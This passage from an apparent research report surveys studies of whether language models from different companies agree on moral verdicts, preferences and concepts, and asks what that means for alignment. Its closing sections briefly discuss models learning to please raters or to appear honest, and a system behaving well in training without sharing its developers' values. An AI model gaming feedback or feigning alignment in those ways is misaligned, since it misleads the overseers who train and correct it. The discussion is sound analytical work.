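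Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If unrelated models that made a mistake chose one wrong option 60 per cent of the time and each of two others 20 per cent of the time, they would match on 44 per cent of their shared mistakes (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04). In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, often because that option was attractive. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

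Kim and colleagues also tested a social judgment by having 20 models rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs. The researchers subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences across models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. Some of this may come from the subtraction, because any quirk in the human rating affects both models' differences. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed their top quarter of applicants. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, whereas only 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰) would have got none if the models' preferences were unrelated. Not all of this exclusion reflects shared error, because even perfect screeners would all reject some of the same people.

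### Moral verdicts from different companies

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, put 500 short moral questions from the ETHICS benchmark to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. The questions asked, for example, whether an act was wrong or an excuse reasonable. Three people from a pool of five also answered each question. On average, pairs of models agreed on 91.2 per cent of questions (a corrected score of 0.815), and pairs of people agreed on 88.1 per cent (0.755).

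Treating the human majority as an answer key also allows a rough correction for accuracy. The three models matched the majority on about 88.6 per cent of the questions. If they departed from it independently, they would agree with one another on about 80 per cent. They agreed on 91.2 per cent, which gives a corrected score of about 0.56. Their ability to predict the majority therefore doesn't fully explain their agreement. For instance, they may have sided with the same minority where the human vote was two to one.

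The models' reasons matched less well than their verdicts, but better than people's reasons did. When an act was wrong, respondents could select any of ten principles, such as harm, honesty or gratitude. For each pair of respondents, Machidon and colleagues divided the number of principles both selected by the number at least one selected. This overlap averaged 0.69 between models, 0.42 between people and 0.35 between a person and a model. High agreement in both verdicts and reasons is evidence against the idea that models handle values arbitrarily. However, the ETHICS questions and their labels have been public for years, so the models may agree partly because they have seen this material.

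In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 scenarios to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Corrected agreement was 0.78 overall. All five gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios, and corrected agreement on the other 21 was only 0.08. Madur concludes that agreement on hard cases is near random despite the high overall figure.

That conclusion is too strong, because Madur chose the 21 scenarios because the models disagreed on them. When five models aren't unanimous, at most four can give the same answer, so at most six of the ten pairs can agree. Agreement on these scenarios therefore couldn't exceed 60 per cent. It averaged 54 per cent, which implies that about 15 of the 21 had a single dissenter. Philosophers also disagree about many of these scenarios, so models may well differ more on hard cases. To measure how much more,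 a researcher would have to choose the hard cases before testing the models, for example by how much people disagree about them.

Models from different companies also rank broad moral concerns alike. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) had ten models from nine companies choose between two acts, about 1,700 times each, and rated the acts with the Elo system used in chess. Of five areas of morality, sanctity had the lowest average rating in every model. If each model's lowest-rated area were random, the chance of all ten matching would be about one in two million. Authority had the highest average in eight models and loyalty in the other two.

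The gaps were small, however. Authority averaged 47 points above sanctity, which in standard Elo corresponds to winning 57 per cent of the time. The middle of the ranking also varied, with care second in Claude Sonnet 4.6 but fourth in Gemini 2.5 Pro. This resembles the pattern in moral representations, where models agree broadly but differ in the details. Differences of ten or twenty points may be noise, though.

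In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) report the highest published figures for agreement between models. They turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 questions with four options, each expressing a different one of ten basic values, such as security or benevolence. They summarised each model by how often it chose each value. These profiles correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 between any two of ten American and Chinese models, compared with −0.79 to 0.98 between two people.

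Two models can have matching profiles of this kind and still disagree often. Each could choose benevolence 15 per cent of the time, but on entirely different questions. The contrast with people is also partly due to sampling error, since each person answered only about 107 questions. For a value chosen 10 per cent of the time, the standard error is about 3 percentage points for a person and about 0.25 points for a model that answers 15,000 questions. When Jen-tse Huang and colleagues averaged over all the people, the correlation with the models' average was 0.99. The common profile may therefore depend mostly on what counts as sensible advice for these problems.

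### Preferences and open-ended answers

A model can also have preferences about matters that aren't moral dilemmas. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question in both orders and fitted a utility to every outcome, with an average μ and a spread σ, so that

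P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. They then compared the models' lists of utilities by cosine similarity. More capable models had more similar utilities, and this held across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is a driving factor, but they didn't test this.

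Less capable models may just have noisier preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that weak models more often preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, while the rate of such cycles fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. This noise lowers the observed similarity, as it does for representations. In an invented example, the true correlation is 0.9 for both a weak pair and a strong pair of models, and reliability is 0.5 for each weak model and 0.95 for each strong one. The observed correlations would be 0.45 and about 0.86, and the apparent convergence would come entirely from the difference in noise.

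Different models give similar replies even to open-ended requests, which leave more room to differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 requests with no single right answer and collected 50 replies to each request from every model. They converted the replies into vectors and measured their cosine similarity. Replies to the same request from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models, while replies to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. Jiang and colleagues offer the range for unrelated requests as a guide to the scale, not as a proper baseline.

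Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a stricter baseline from pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8, the threshold for near-repetition, because they shared a topic and a format. The replies that Jiang and colleagues had collected passed the threshold two to three times as often, so some similarity remains beyond shared topic and format.

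The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for one, 80.5 per cent of the replies compared time to a river. The share was 90.2 per cent in replies from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had tested. Replies about time were among the least varied across 12 topics, so the example exaggerates the general tendency. Neither team asked people for metaphors, and many people might also have said "river". Still, the example shows that models can agree closely on a question with no single correct answer.

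### The same model, different answers

Models that agree on one version of a question may disagree on another if their verdicts depend on its wording or language. Madur's scenarios included ten pairs of paraphrases, and every model gave the same verdict on both versions for at least nine pairs. This stability is reassuring only if the models also respond to small changes in wording that alter the meaning.

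Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, compared how people and language models responded to changes in the wording of 30 moral scenarios. One described a man who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him". On a scale where negative numbers mean immoral, changing "shame" to "shave" raised people's average rating from −2.94 to 0.48, but GPT-4o-mini's only from −3.90 to −3.82. In another scenario, someone closed a lift door on an elderly neighbour. Replacing the neighbour with an elderly mosquito raised people's rating from −2.36 to 1.22 and the model's from −3.47 to −3.28. Models that respond to familiar phrases in this way could agree with one another on well-known scenarios without judging the acts described. Different models also gave very different answers to the reworded scenarios. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and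 stronger ones may do better.

Changing the language has a larger effect. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models in six languages. On dilemmas that speakers of each language had also judged, the models matched those speakers' verdicts most closely in English (0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1) and least closely in Hindi (0.32). Arabic was second lowest at 0.47, while the scores for Russian, Chinese and Spanish lay between 0.57 and 0.63. The models also did better in English than in Chinese on a benchmark that Chinese annotators had labelled, though they did best in Russian.

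These gaps may arise because the models understand Hindi less well, not because they hold different values in different languages. One model's explanations were more uniform than the verdicts. It reasoned mainly about consequences in every language except Hindi, where it reasoned mainly about duty. Giving the same models mathematics questions in the same six languages would help explain the gaps. If their mathematics answers were equally poor in Hindi, language ability would be the likelier cause.

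Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, looks at ordinary use instead of test questions. It covers 309,815 conversations in 20 languages in which users asked one of three Claude models for something subjective, such as advice about a job. An automated tool marked which of 339 values each reply expressed, and the researchers reduced these to four scales. After the researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the user's own values, Claude Opus 4.7 leaned furthest towards caution and Claude Sonnet 4.6 towards deference to the user. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and the most rigour in English and Russian.

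The differences between models are small. On the scale from deference to caution, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 were 0.38 standard deviations apart. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread for both models, a random Opus 4.7 reply would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 reply about 61 per cent of the time. The four scales capture only 15 per cent of the variation, and some of them, such as depth versus brevity, are closer to style than to morality. The Decoder notes that Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels and that Anthropic couldn't fully rule out a language bias in them. Even so, the study shows that models from one company can differ measurably in the values they express.

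### How post-training can change a verdict

Anthropic thinks character training, which shapes how a model behaves as an assistant, probably contributes to these differences. It is part of post-training, which comes after a model has learned to predict text. In principle, it can change a model's judgments without changing its concepts.

Suppose a model places acts on an internal scale of wrongness, with a white lie at 0.3, breaking a promise to a friend at 0.5 and reading a partner's messages at 0.7. With a cut-off of 0.4, the model classes the broken promise as wrong. If post-training raises the cut-off to 0.6, the model classes it as acceptable. The three acts keep the same positions on the scale, so every measure of representational similarity stays the same. If two companies started from identical models and chose different cut-offs, their models would disagree about every act placed between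 the two.

Madur compared five models with their reasoning mode on and off, and found that a model's verdicts can change even when its weights stay the same. The majority verdict over three attempts changed on 1 per cent of the scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8 per cent for DeepSeek and 9 per cent for Qwen. Some of these changes may be random, since repeated attempts in the same mode also differed on up to 7 per cent of scenarios. In all five models, the ethical theory that the model named as its basis changed more often than the verdict.

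Retraining can have a larger effect on preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, with members based on United States census data. This reduced the model's political bias, including in scenarios outside the training set. The effect may have extended to those scenarios because the model applied concepts it already had in a new way, but confirming this would require comparing its representations before and after retraining. Post-training probably changes concepts somewhat, since Yu and colleagues found that it strengthened some moral directions and weakened others.

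It is less clear whether post-training makes models from different companies more alike. Goel and colleagues provide the closest evidence, from base and instruction-tuned versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the models' CAPA scores, where 0 means no more agreement than their accuracy alone would produce.

| Pair of models | Base versions | Tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
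| Falcon3 and Llama 3.1 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon3 and Mistral | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Agreement was higher after tuning in every pair. Goel and colleagues suggest this may be because developers use similar sets of instructions. Another possible cause is that tuned models are more confident. CAPA compares probabilities, so two identical models that always gave the correct one of two options a probability of 70 per cent would score 0, because their observed and expected agreement would both be 58 per cent. Greater confidence could therefore raise the score even if the models' preferred answers stayed the same. These questions also had correct answers, so tuning might affect moral verdicts differently.

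Anthropic's alignment researchers made models choose between two legitimate values, such as business success and social equity when setting prices for richer and poorer regions, and found many cases in which the models behaved differently. The researchers argue that when a developer's written guidelines don't settle a conflict, training gives models mixed signals and they resolve it in different ways. Post-training might therefore make models agree more on the questions that every company's guidelines cover, such as cruelty, and let them diverge on the rest.

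No published study appears to compare the moral verdicts of base and tuned models across several companies. Base models often don't answer questions directly, but a researcher could show them a few example questions with answers, then compare the probabilities they give to "wrong" and "acceptable" as the next word. The same models would also answer true-or-false mathematics questions, with the same correction for chance. If post-training raised agreement on morals much more than on mathematics, it would be a likely source of the 90 per cent agreement among today's leading models.

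## Telling the subject's structure from shared training

Models from different companies have more in common than post-training. Most are transformers trained on much of the same web text, and *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) notes that completely independent training data is unattainable for today's large models. Some models also learn from text that other models wrote.

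Any of these could make models agree on a subject, whether or not the subject's structure also does. In mathematics, that structure includes facts such as that every second whole number is even. For values, it could include facts about people, such as that injuries hurt and broken promises cause resentment. Such facts could lead models to similar values even if there were no moral truths.

| Cause of agreement | Expected in mathematics | Expected in values | Test |
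|---|---|---|---|
| The subject itself | Agreement survives a change of language or notation | Agreement survives a change of language or culture | Train models on text from separate communities |
| Shared text | Models agree most on common numbers and familiar notation | Models agree most on acts that people often discuss, and share the writers' opinions | Vary how much text the models share |
| Shared architecture | Networks of one design represent numbers more alike than networks of different designs do | The same pattern for moral words | Train different designs on the same text |
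| Learning from other models | Models repeat one another's mistakes and preferred methods | Models repeat one another's verdicts on close cases | Train models on the output of different teachers |

### Shared data and shared tasks

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of small networks and controlled how much their data and tasks overlapped. The networks were image classifiers, networks that compress and reconstruct pictures, and small GPT-style language models. To vary the overlap in data, they gave both networks the same classes of picture and changed the proportion of individual pictures the two shared. To vary the overlap in tasks, they changed how many classes the two networks had in common. They repeated each image experiment with ten random starting points and each text experiment with six, and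 measured similarity mainly with CKA. Similarity rose with both kinds of overlap in nearly every setting.

In the task experiment, networks that shared a class also shared its pictures, so data and task varied together. To separate the two, Li and colleagues made a set of pictures that each combine a shape, a digit and a colour. Both networks saw the same pictures, but the overlap between their labels varied. At the lowest overlap, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit, while at the highest, both learned to name all three attributes.

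Li and colleagues used mutual information to measure how closely similarity follows overlap. It is 0 when the amount of overlap gives no information about similarity. It was 0.747 when data and task overlap rose together, compared with 0.360 and 0.566 when only one of them changed. A higher value does not necessarily mean that similarity rose further.

Another weakness of the experiment with fixed pictures is that the tasks became harder as they became more alike, because the number of classes grew from 8 or 10 to 800. By the contravariance principle, harder tasks could make networks more alike even without a shared task. Comparing two 800-class tasks that share no attributes would show whether difficulty alone has this effect. The networks were also small. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, a later version of the paper, extends the work to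 large language models and reports clear evidence for classifiers but weaker trends for models that generate text.

A similar design could compare mathematics with values. One pair of language models would share all their mathematical text but none of their moral text, and another pair would share only the moral text. If mathematics itself makes models agree, sharing the mathematical text should hardly raise agreement on mathematics, because the models would represent numbers similarly anyway. If values depend on the text, sharing the moral text should raise agreement on values much more.

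### Architecture and the timing of agreement

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* compares three models that read text from left to right (Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B) with the encoder of FLAN-T5, which takes in a whole sentence at once. In the middle layers, CKA was 0.16 to 0.42 among the left-to-right models but at most 0.11 between any of them and FLAN-T5. The ranges for neighbour overlap largely coincided, at 0.19 to 0.43 among the left-to-right models and 0.10 to 0.40 between them and FLAN-T5. Architecture may not explain the whole gap in CKA, because FLAN-T5 also had a different training objective.

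Whether training appears to make networks more alike can depend on the measure. CKA between Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 fell from about 0.81 before training to 0.01 after it, while neighbour overlap rose from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.30. The study attributes the fall in CKA to a few very large activations in trained models. Usama and Chang's high CKA scores for untrained networks may therefore be weaker evidence about architecture than they seem.

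Architecture can explain a gap in agreement between subjects only if a design suits one subject better. This happens with numbers. Fu and colleagues' transformer learned to represent last digits in a readable form, while an LSTM trained on the same text learned almost nothing about them. Two transformers might therefore agree on numbers partly because both are transformers. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on moral words.

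Another clue is when agreement appears during training. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) followed pairs of vision networks through training and fitted a rotation between them after each epoch (one pass through the training pictures). Nearly all the agreement appeared in the first epoch, well before the networks reached their best accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this early agreement to the statistics of the pictures and the design of the networks, and see it as a challenge to the contravariance principle.

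That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. One epoch of ImageNet contains more than a million pictures, which can be enough for a network to learn much of its task. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures might miss later changes. Since the paired networks learned from the same dataset, the experiment can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the design.

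Their test with unfamiliar pictures is more useful here. They showed the trained networks 17 kinds of altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise. The early layers stayed as similar as before, but the deeper layers diverged, and more so on the kinds of image the networks classified less accurately. Networks seem to represent an object alike until they can no longer recognise it, and then to fail in different ways.

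A researcher could do the same with language models, using sums of very long numbers and moral questions about invented customs. Two models that had learned a general method of addition should stay similar on the long sums. If they also stayed similar on the invented customs, they would share more than verdicts on familiar questions. The researcher would need more than one set of inputs, because *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* found that the relative similarity of vision models can change from one dataset to another, depending on the models' training objective.

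### What 162 vision models have in common

If a subject's structure produces agreement, the features that recur across models should be ones that describe the subject well. Mahner, Lam and colleagues tested this on 22,248 pictures of everyday objects in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026). They reduced each model's table of similarities between the pictures to 50 dimensions, one of which might give high scores to animals. They then matched each dimension with a counterpart in every other model and averaged the strength of the matches, corrected for chance. The scores ranged from about 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of a single model typically matched at 0.84, which is the practical ceiling.

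People then looked at the highest-scoring pictures for 1,059 of the dimensions. They found no common theme in 78 per cent of the dimensions least shared across models, compared with 4 per cent of the most shared. About 80 per cent of the most shared dimensions grouped pictures by object or concept, sometimes together with appearance.

The evidence gave little support to the usual explanations. Architecture had no significant effect among 64 models trained on the same task and pictures. A model's average score was almost unrelated to its size (a correlation of 0.08) or its accuracy (−0.04). Models trained on a larger version of ImageNet scored no higher than their counterparts trained on the smaller one.

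Narrowly trained networks scored lower, however. Networks trained on single visual tasks, such as removing noise, averaged 0.05 to 0.12, depending on the type of task, compared with a median of 0.22 across all the models. In a separate comparison, a network trained only on faces scored 0.056, while similar networks trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106.

The study also can't rule out that shared data produced the shared dimensions. It tests whether some kinds of training data give a model more of these dimensions than others, but if nearly every training set contains many animals because people like photographing them, nearly every model will have an animal dimension, and comparing models won't reveal the cause. Mahner and colleagues argue that the visual world is responsible, since models with more shared dimensions also better predict monkeys' brain activity and people's similarity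 judgments. But monkeys and people may agree on animals for reasons that tell us little about abstract concepts.

At most, the result suggests that models are more likely to share concepts that people can easily name. "Cruel" is as easy to name as "seven", so the result gives no reason to expect a difference between values and mathematics.

### Words that appear together

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* also tests what makes words similar within each of its four models. It uses 12 pairs of related words and 12 pairs of synonyms, chosen so that the words in each pair don't look alike. "Doctor" and "hospital" would be related words, and "doctor" and "physician" would be synonyms. The related words were closer than chance at every layer tested in Qwen2 and Mistral, but only at the first and last layers in FLAN-T5. In Phi-3, they narrowly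 missed significance at most layers. The synonyms were closer than chance at every layer tested only in Mistral.

If models organised words purely by meaning, synonyms should have been the easier case. The study suggests that related words cluster because they appear together in text. Writers often mention a doctor and a hospital in the same paragraph, but seldom use both "doctor" and "physician". If that explanation is right, two models could both place "guilt" near "punishment", or "theorem" near "proof", just because both were trained on texts that mention them together.

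With only 12 pairs of each kind, the test could easily have missed a real effect for synonyms. Appearing together also can't fully explain such patterns, because Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence naming two months and found that the months still form a circle. Repeating the test with "twelve" and "dozen" and with "cruel" and "heartless" would show whether mathematical synonyms hold together better than moral ones.

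### Models trained on different languages

Splitting a web collection in half is the simplest way to give two models separate text, but both halves would contain the same opinions and notation. Text in different languages is a better test because it comes from partly separate communities.

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, come closest to comparing subjects in this way. They compared translations of 1,010 everyday concepts using word-embedding models trained separately on Wikipedia in 41 languages. For each word, they found its 100 nearest neighbours in one language and correlated its similarities to them with the similarities between the translated words in another language. They repeated this in the other direction and averaged the two correlations.

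Words for numbers, times and close relatives aligned best, with scores between 0.49 and 0.84. "Dog" scored 0.37, "sad" 0.32 and "feather" 0.12. "Beautiful" matched poorly with French "beau". "Beautiful" had similarities of 0.55 to "colourful" and 0.51 to "delicate", but "beau" had similarities of only 0.22 and 0.20 to the French equivalents. Grammar may partly explain this, because "beau" is only the masculine form and "belle" appears in other contexts.

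The high scores for numbers support the claim that models agree more on mathematics. But the groups containing "aunt" and "week" scored just as well, and these words refer to social relationships and human conventions. Thompson and colleagues conclude that alignment depends on how tightly a set of words is organised. Kinship terms, for example, differ mainly by sex and generation. Many moral words may lack such organisation, which would make them harder to align even if people everywhere used them to express the same judgments.

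Some of the advantage for numbers may also come from the measure. When Thompson and colleagues compared two models trained on different English texts, the average score was 0.53, but "thirty" scored 0.98, so number words are easier to measure consistently even within one language. A number's neighbours also include a few very similar words (the other numbers) and many unrelated ones. Two models can get a high correlation just by separating these two groups, much as they can by separating good acts from bad. Comparing each word only with others from its own subject would remove this advantage.

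Word meanings aligned better overall between languages whose speakers had more similar customs. This held for kinship and time words but not for numbers. It didn't clearly hold for emotion words, so a subject that seems personal doesn't necessarily vary with culture. Lewis et al. (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found that abstract meanings vary more than concrete ones across 35 languages, whereas Thompson and colleagues found no significant effect of concreteness. Both studies used Wikipedia, where some articles are translations of others, so even texts in different languages aren't fully independent.

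Language models trained on different languages also share some structure. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) took three versions of BERT, one trained only on English, one on Chinese and one on French. They ran *The Little Prince* through each model in its own language, fitted rotations on half of the roughly 1,650 sentences and tested them on the rest. The average correlation was 0.115 higher than for untrained models, and it reached 0.154 in the later middle layers. The effect is small, but it can't come from shared training sentences, although the models did share an architecture and a training task. Testing the rotation separately on sentences about numbers and sentences about right and wrong would extend the experiment to this report's question.

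In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English concepts. They trained 40 small models with the same design. Some learned only English, and the others learned English and one of eight other languages. The researchers aligned each pair of models on 3,000 common English words, then measured where 1,000 other concepts lay along 50 contrasts, such as sacred–secular and individualism–collectivism. In every comparison, the bilingual models differed from the English-only models more than English-only models with different random starts differed from one another. The difference remained even when both models had seen the same English documents.

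Giving the two models separate English documents had no consistent effect on the size of the difference. This suggests that the kind of text matters more than whether two models are trained on the same pages, and that training them on separate halves of a web collection would be a poor test of independence. Mukherjee and colleagues report that the second language also had little effect on which concepts were neighbours, increasing disagreement by an average of only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models differed mostly in where concepts lay along the contrasts.

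These results don't show whether values changed more than mathematics, because the concepts tested included values, religion, food and clothing but none from mathematics. The models had 310 million parameters and saw at most about 100 million tokens, and each bilingual version used only one random start. It would be easy to add number words and contrasts such as odd–even to the test.

### Removing moral language

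A more direct experiment would remove moral language from the training text. By Atari and colleagues' estimates, moral talk is rare enough that this would remove little data. The researcher would train one model on the full text, a second on the text without sentences containing words such as "wrong", "cruel" or "fair", and a third on the text with an equal amount of other material removed. The researcher would then give all three models plain descriptions of acts, such as "She hid his medicine" and "She fetched his medicine".

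If the second model still separated harmful from helpful acts, and arranged them much as the full model did, the agreement couldn't depend on explicit moral judgments, but it could still depend on how people tell stories. Text that never uses the word "cruel" can still describe victims crying and bystanders intervening, so a further version would have to filter out those reactions too.

Fu and colleagues' experiment with randomly drawn numbers suggests a similar test for values. A researcher could replace every evaluative word in the training text with one drawn at random, keeping each word as common as before. If two models trained on differently shuffled text still agreed on "kind" and "cruel", the cause would have to be word frequency or spelling, because the contexts would no longer carry any information about the words.

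To test whether models agree because they learned from other models, a researcher could train several student models with the same design on text written by different teacher models, and compare them with students trained on human text. One teacher could use an unusual method of long division and treat broken promises as trivial. If its students picked up both habits, copying could produce agreement in either subject. An answer key would expose copied mistakes in mathematics, but a copied moral verdict would look like any other agreement. Models trained only on text from before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, would be a useful comparison because that text contains little chatbot output.

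### Why agreement is weak evidence of truth

Ten models that all call an act wrong may seem like ten witnesses. But if they learned from the same text, they are more like ten people who read the same newspaper. Suppose that n models are equally reliable and that the average correlation between their errors is ρ. Averaging their judgments is then worth as much as averaging those of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

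independent models. With ten models and an invented correlation of 0.8, this is 10/8.2, or about 1.2. No number of further models could raise it above 1/0.8, or 1.25.

Even an independently trained model's verdicts are evidence of moral truth only if they depend on what is true. A model that has learned what most writers think will give the same verdict whether the writers are right or wrong. Models trained only on newspapers and sermons from a slaveholding society might agree that slavery was acceptable, but their agreement would be evidence of what that society believed. Agreement between models trained on texts from unconnected societies would be stronger evidence of moral truth, because it could not come from shared texts. It could still come from emotions common to people everywhere, which some philosophers would count as a basis for morality and others would not.

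The same caution applies to mathematics where people have settled something by convention. Most models will answer that 1 is not a prime number, but mathematicians chose that definition, and some still counted 1 as prime in the early twentieth century. The decimal numerals behind the last-digit circles are also a convention, and Thompson and colleagues found traces of older counting systems in their data. Number words of 50 or more aligned less well between languages that construct them differently. French, for example, builds its word for 80 from four twenties. Danish words that preserve an old system based on twenties also aligned slightly worse than other Danish number words.

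Mathematicians can check a claim without relying on agreement, though. Anyone can check 7 × 8 by counting out seven rows of eight coins, and a computer program can check each step of a formal proof. These checks give the same result in any notation. Moral verdicts have no comparable check, so if models agree on a verdict because they share a mistake, comparing more models trained on the same text won't reveal it.

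## What agreement or disagreement on values means for alignment

If every capable learner formed the concept of human values that people have, developers might be able to aim an AI system at that concept without having to define it. This requires models to agree with people, and agreement between models is only indirect evidence of that. If models trained in different ways all form a concept, the next model will probably form it too, but their shared concept could still differ from the human one.

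### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The alignment researcher John Wentworth hypothesises that most physical systems have natural abstractions, that people's everyday concepts are among them, and that a wide range of learners will find them. A natural abstraction is a concept that summarises everything about a thing that matters to almost any object far away from it. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* explains the idea with an example similar to this one: an astronomer needs to know little about a star except its mass and motion to predict the paths of planets, comets and other distant objects.

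In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth uses the hypothesis to argue that alignment might turn out to be fairly easy:

1. A system that predicts people well must contain information about their values, because values affect what people do.
2. Human values are a natural abstraction, so the system will represent them in a simple form, such as a single direction.
3. Training on human feedback can make a system pursue a concept that it already represents simply.
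4. Such training may therefore produce a system that pursues human values.

A good predictor almost trivially contains information about human values. A simulation of every molecule in a person's body would contain that person's values, but nobody would know where to look for them. The argument therefore depends on the representation being simple. Wentworth points out that networks with different designs and training data often represent "tree" with one neuron or direction, although real trees are very complicated. He expects values to be part of the concept of a human, roughly as branching patterns are part of the concept of a tree. He gave a 70 per cent chance that many kinds of predictive system would end up with a simple representation of human values.

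Wentworth later narrowed this claim in a comment on *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He was at least 85 per cent confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but less sure that values themselves are, mainly because values differ so much between cultures. For example, two people may share a concept of liberty but disagree about how much safety to give up for it. Models could likewise share the concept but disagree about how much liberty matters.

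The training step is the weakest. Human feedback is only a proxy for human values, because raters sometimes approve of confident mistakes. Suppose a system already has a simple concept of helpfulness. If the feedback is noisy, "give helpful answers" explains the ratings about as well as anything else, so training may settle on it. If the feedback is plentiful and consistent, "give answers that raters approve of" explains the ratings better, because it also predicts the raters' mistakes. So for training to settle on helpfulness, the feedback has to be good enough to identify it but too poor to reveal those mistakes.

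Wentworth concedes that there may be no such middle range, and gives this step a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success. Multiplying that by 70 per cent gives 7 to 14 per cent, in line with his overall estimate of about 10 per cent. One commenter on *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* thinks that noisy data is unlikely to be enough, and that the plan amounts to solving "eliciting latent knowledge", the open problem of getting a model to report what it knows instead of what people would accept.

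### Representing a value without pursuing it

A language model can represent honesty without being honest, just as a con artist can understand trust well enough to exploit it. So even identical representations of honesty in two models wouldn't show that either model is honest.

Understanding the suffering of others doesn't always lead even people to care about it, since some torturers understand pain precisely and use that understanding to cause more of it. Some people nevertheless argue that a sufficiently intelligent system would fully understand the suffering of others and would therefore care about it. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists this among the common arguments for rushing to build superintelligence.

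Understanding a value early in training may still make a system more likely to pursue it. Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares AI training with evolution. Natural selection could not have made early humans want to maximise their genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. Language models learn what "honesty" and "harmlessness" mean during pre-training, before developers try to shape their motives. This gives developers an advantage that evolution lacked, although training can still lead a system to pursue something else that earns the same rewards, such as appearing honest.

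*The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* warns that a system that understands what its developers want is better placed to behave well during training without sharing their values. A commenter expects the opposite effect, because a system is more likely to adopt the intended goal if it has an accurate concept of it. Both effects seem possible, and measuring representations can't show which is larger. Researchers would have to examine how a system acts when honesty puts it at a disadvantage.

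### Concepts that depend on the thinker

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth considers what would follow if natural abstraction failed badly. People's words would have no faithful translation into the concepts of a powerful AI system. Developers couldn't give the system human values, and even "do what I mean" would fail, because the system would have no concept close enough to what they meant. Wentworth thinks this is roughly Yudkowsky's view, and gives it a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being right.

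Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't be surprised to find a concept of electrons in an advanced system, because electrons are part of the environment. He expects larger differences in concepts that depend partly on the thinker. For example, what counts as "easy to understand" depends on who is trying to understand it, and a system that finds nothing effortful might have no such concept. He thinks human values and corrigibility depend heavily on the thinker. On this account, models should agree more on mathematics than on values, because concepts like prime numbers don't have that heavy dependence.

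Several commenters objected that to predict people, a system has to model whatever their behaviour depends on, including their values. One compared this to predicting students' mistakes in a mathematics problem, which is easier if you know the correct answer. The objection is convincing for language models, but it shows only that they will represent human values as facts about humans. They might use quite different concepts to evaluate their own options.

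Another commenter argued that a system whose concepts had nothing in common with ours couldn't learn from our physics books either, and would have to rediscover science slowly for itself. This is a good argument against complete divergence, but it doesn't rule out the more worrying case of a system that shares our mathematics and physics without sharing our values. Such a system would be highly capable, and we couldn't infer its concept of harm from its success in science.

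Yudkowsky mainly doubts that current training methods can reliably aim a system at any intended goal, even one it represents well. Wentworth also thinks they probably can't, so both would see agreement on value concepts as solving only part of the problem.

### Concepts that converge under shared conditions

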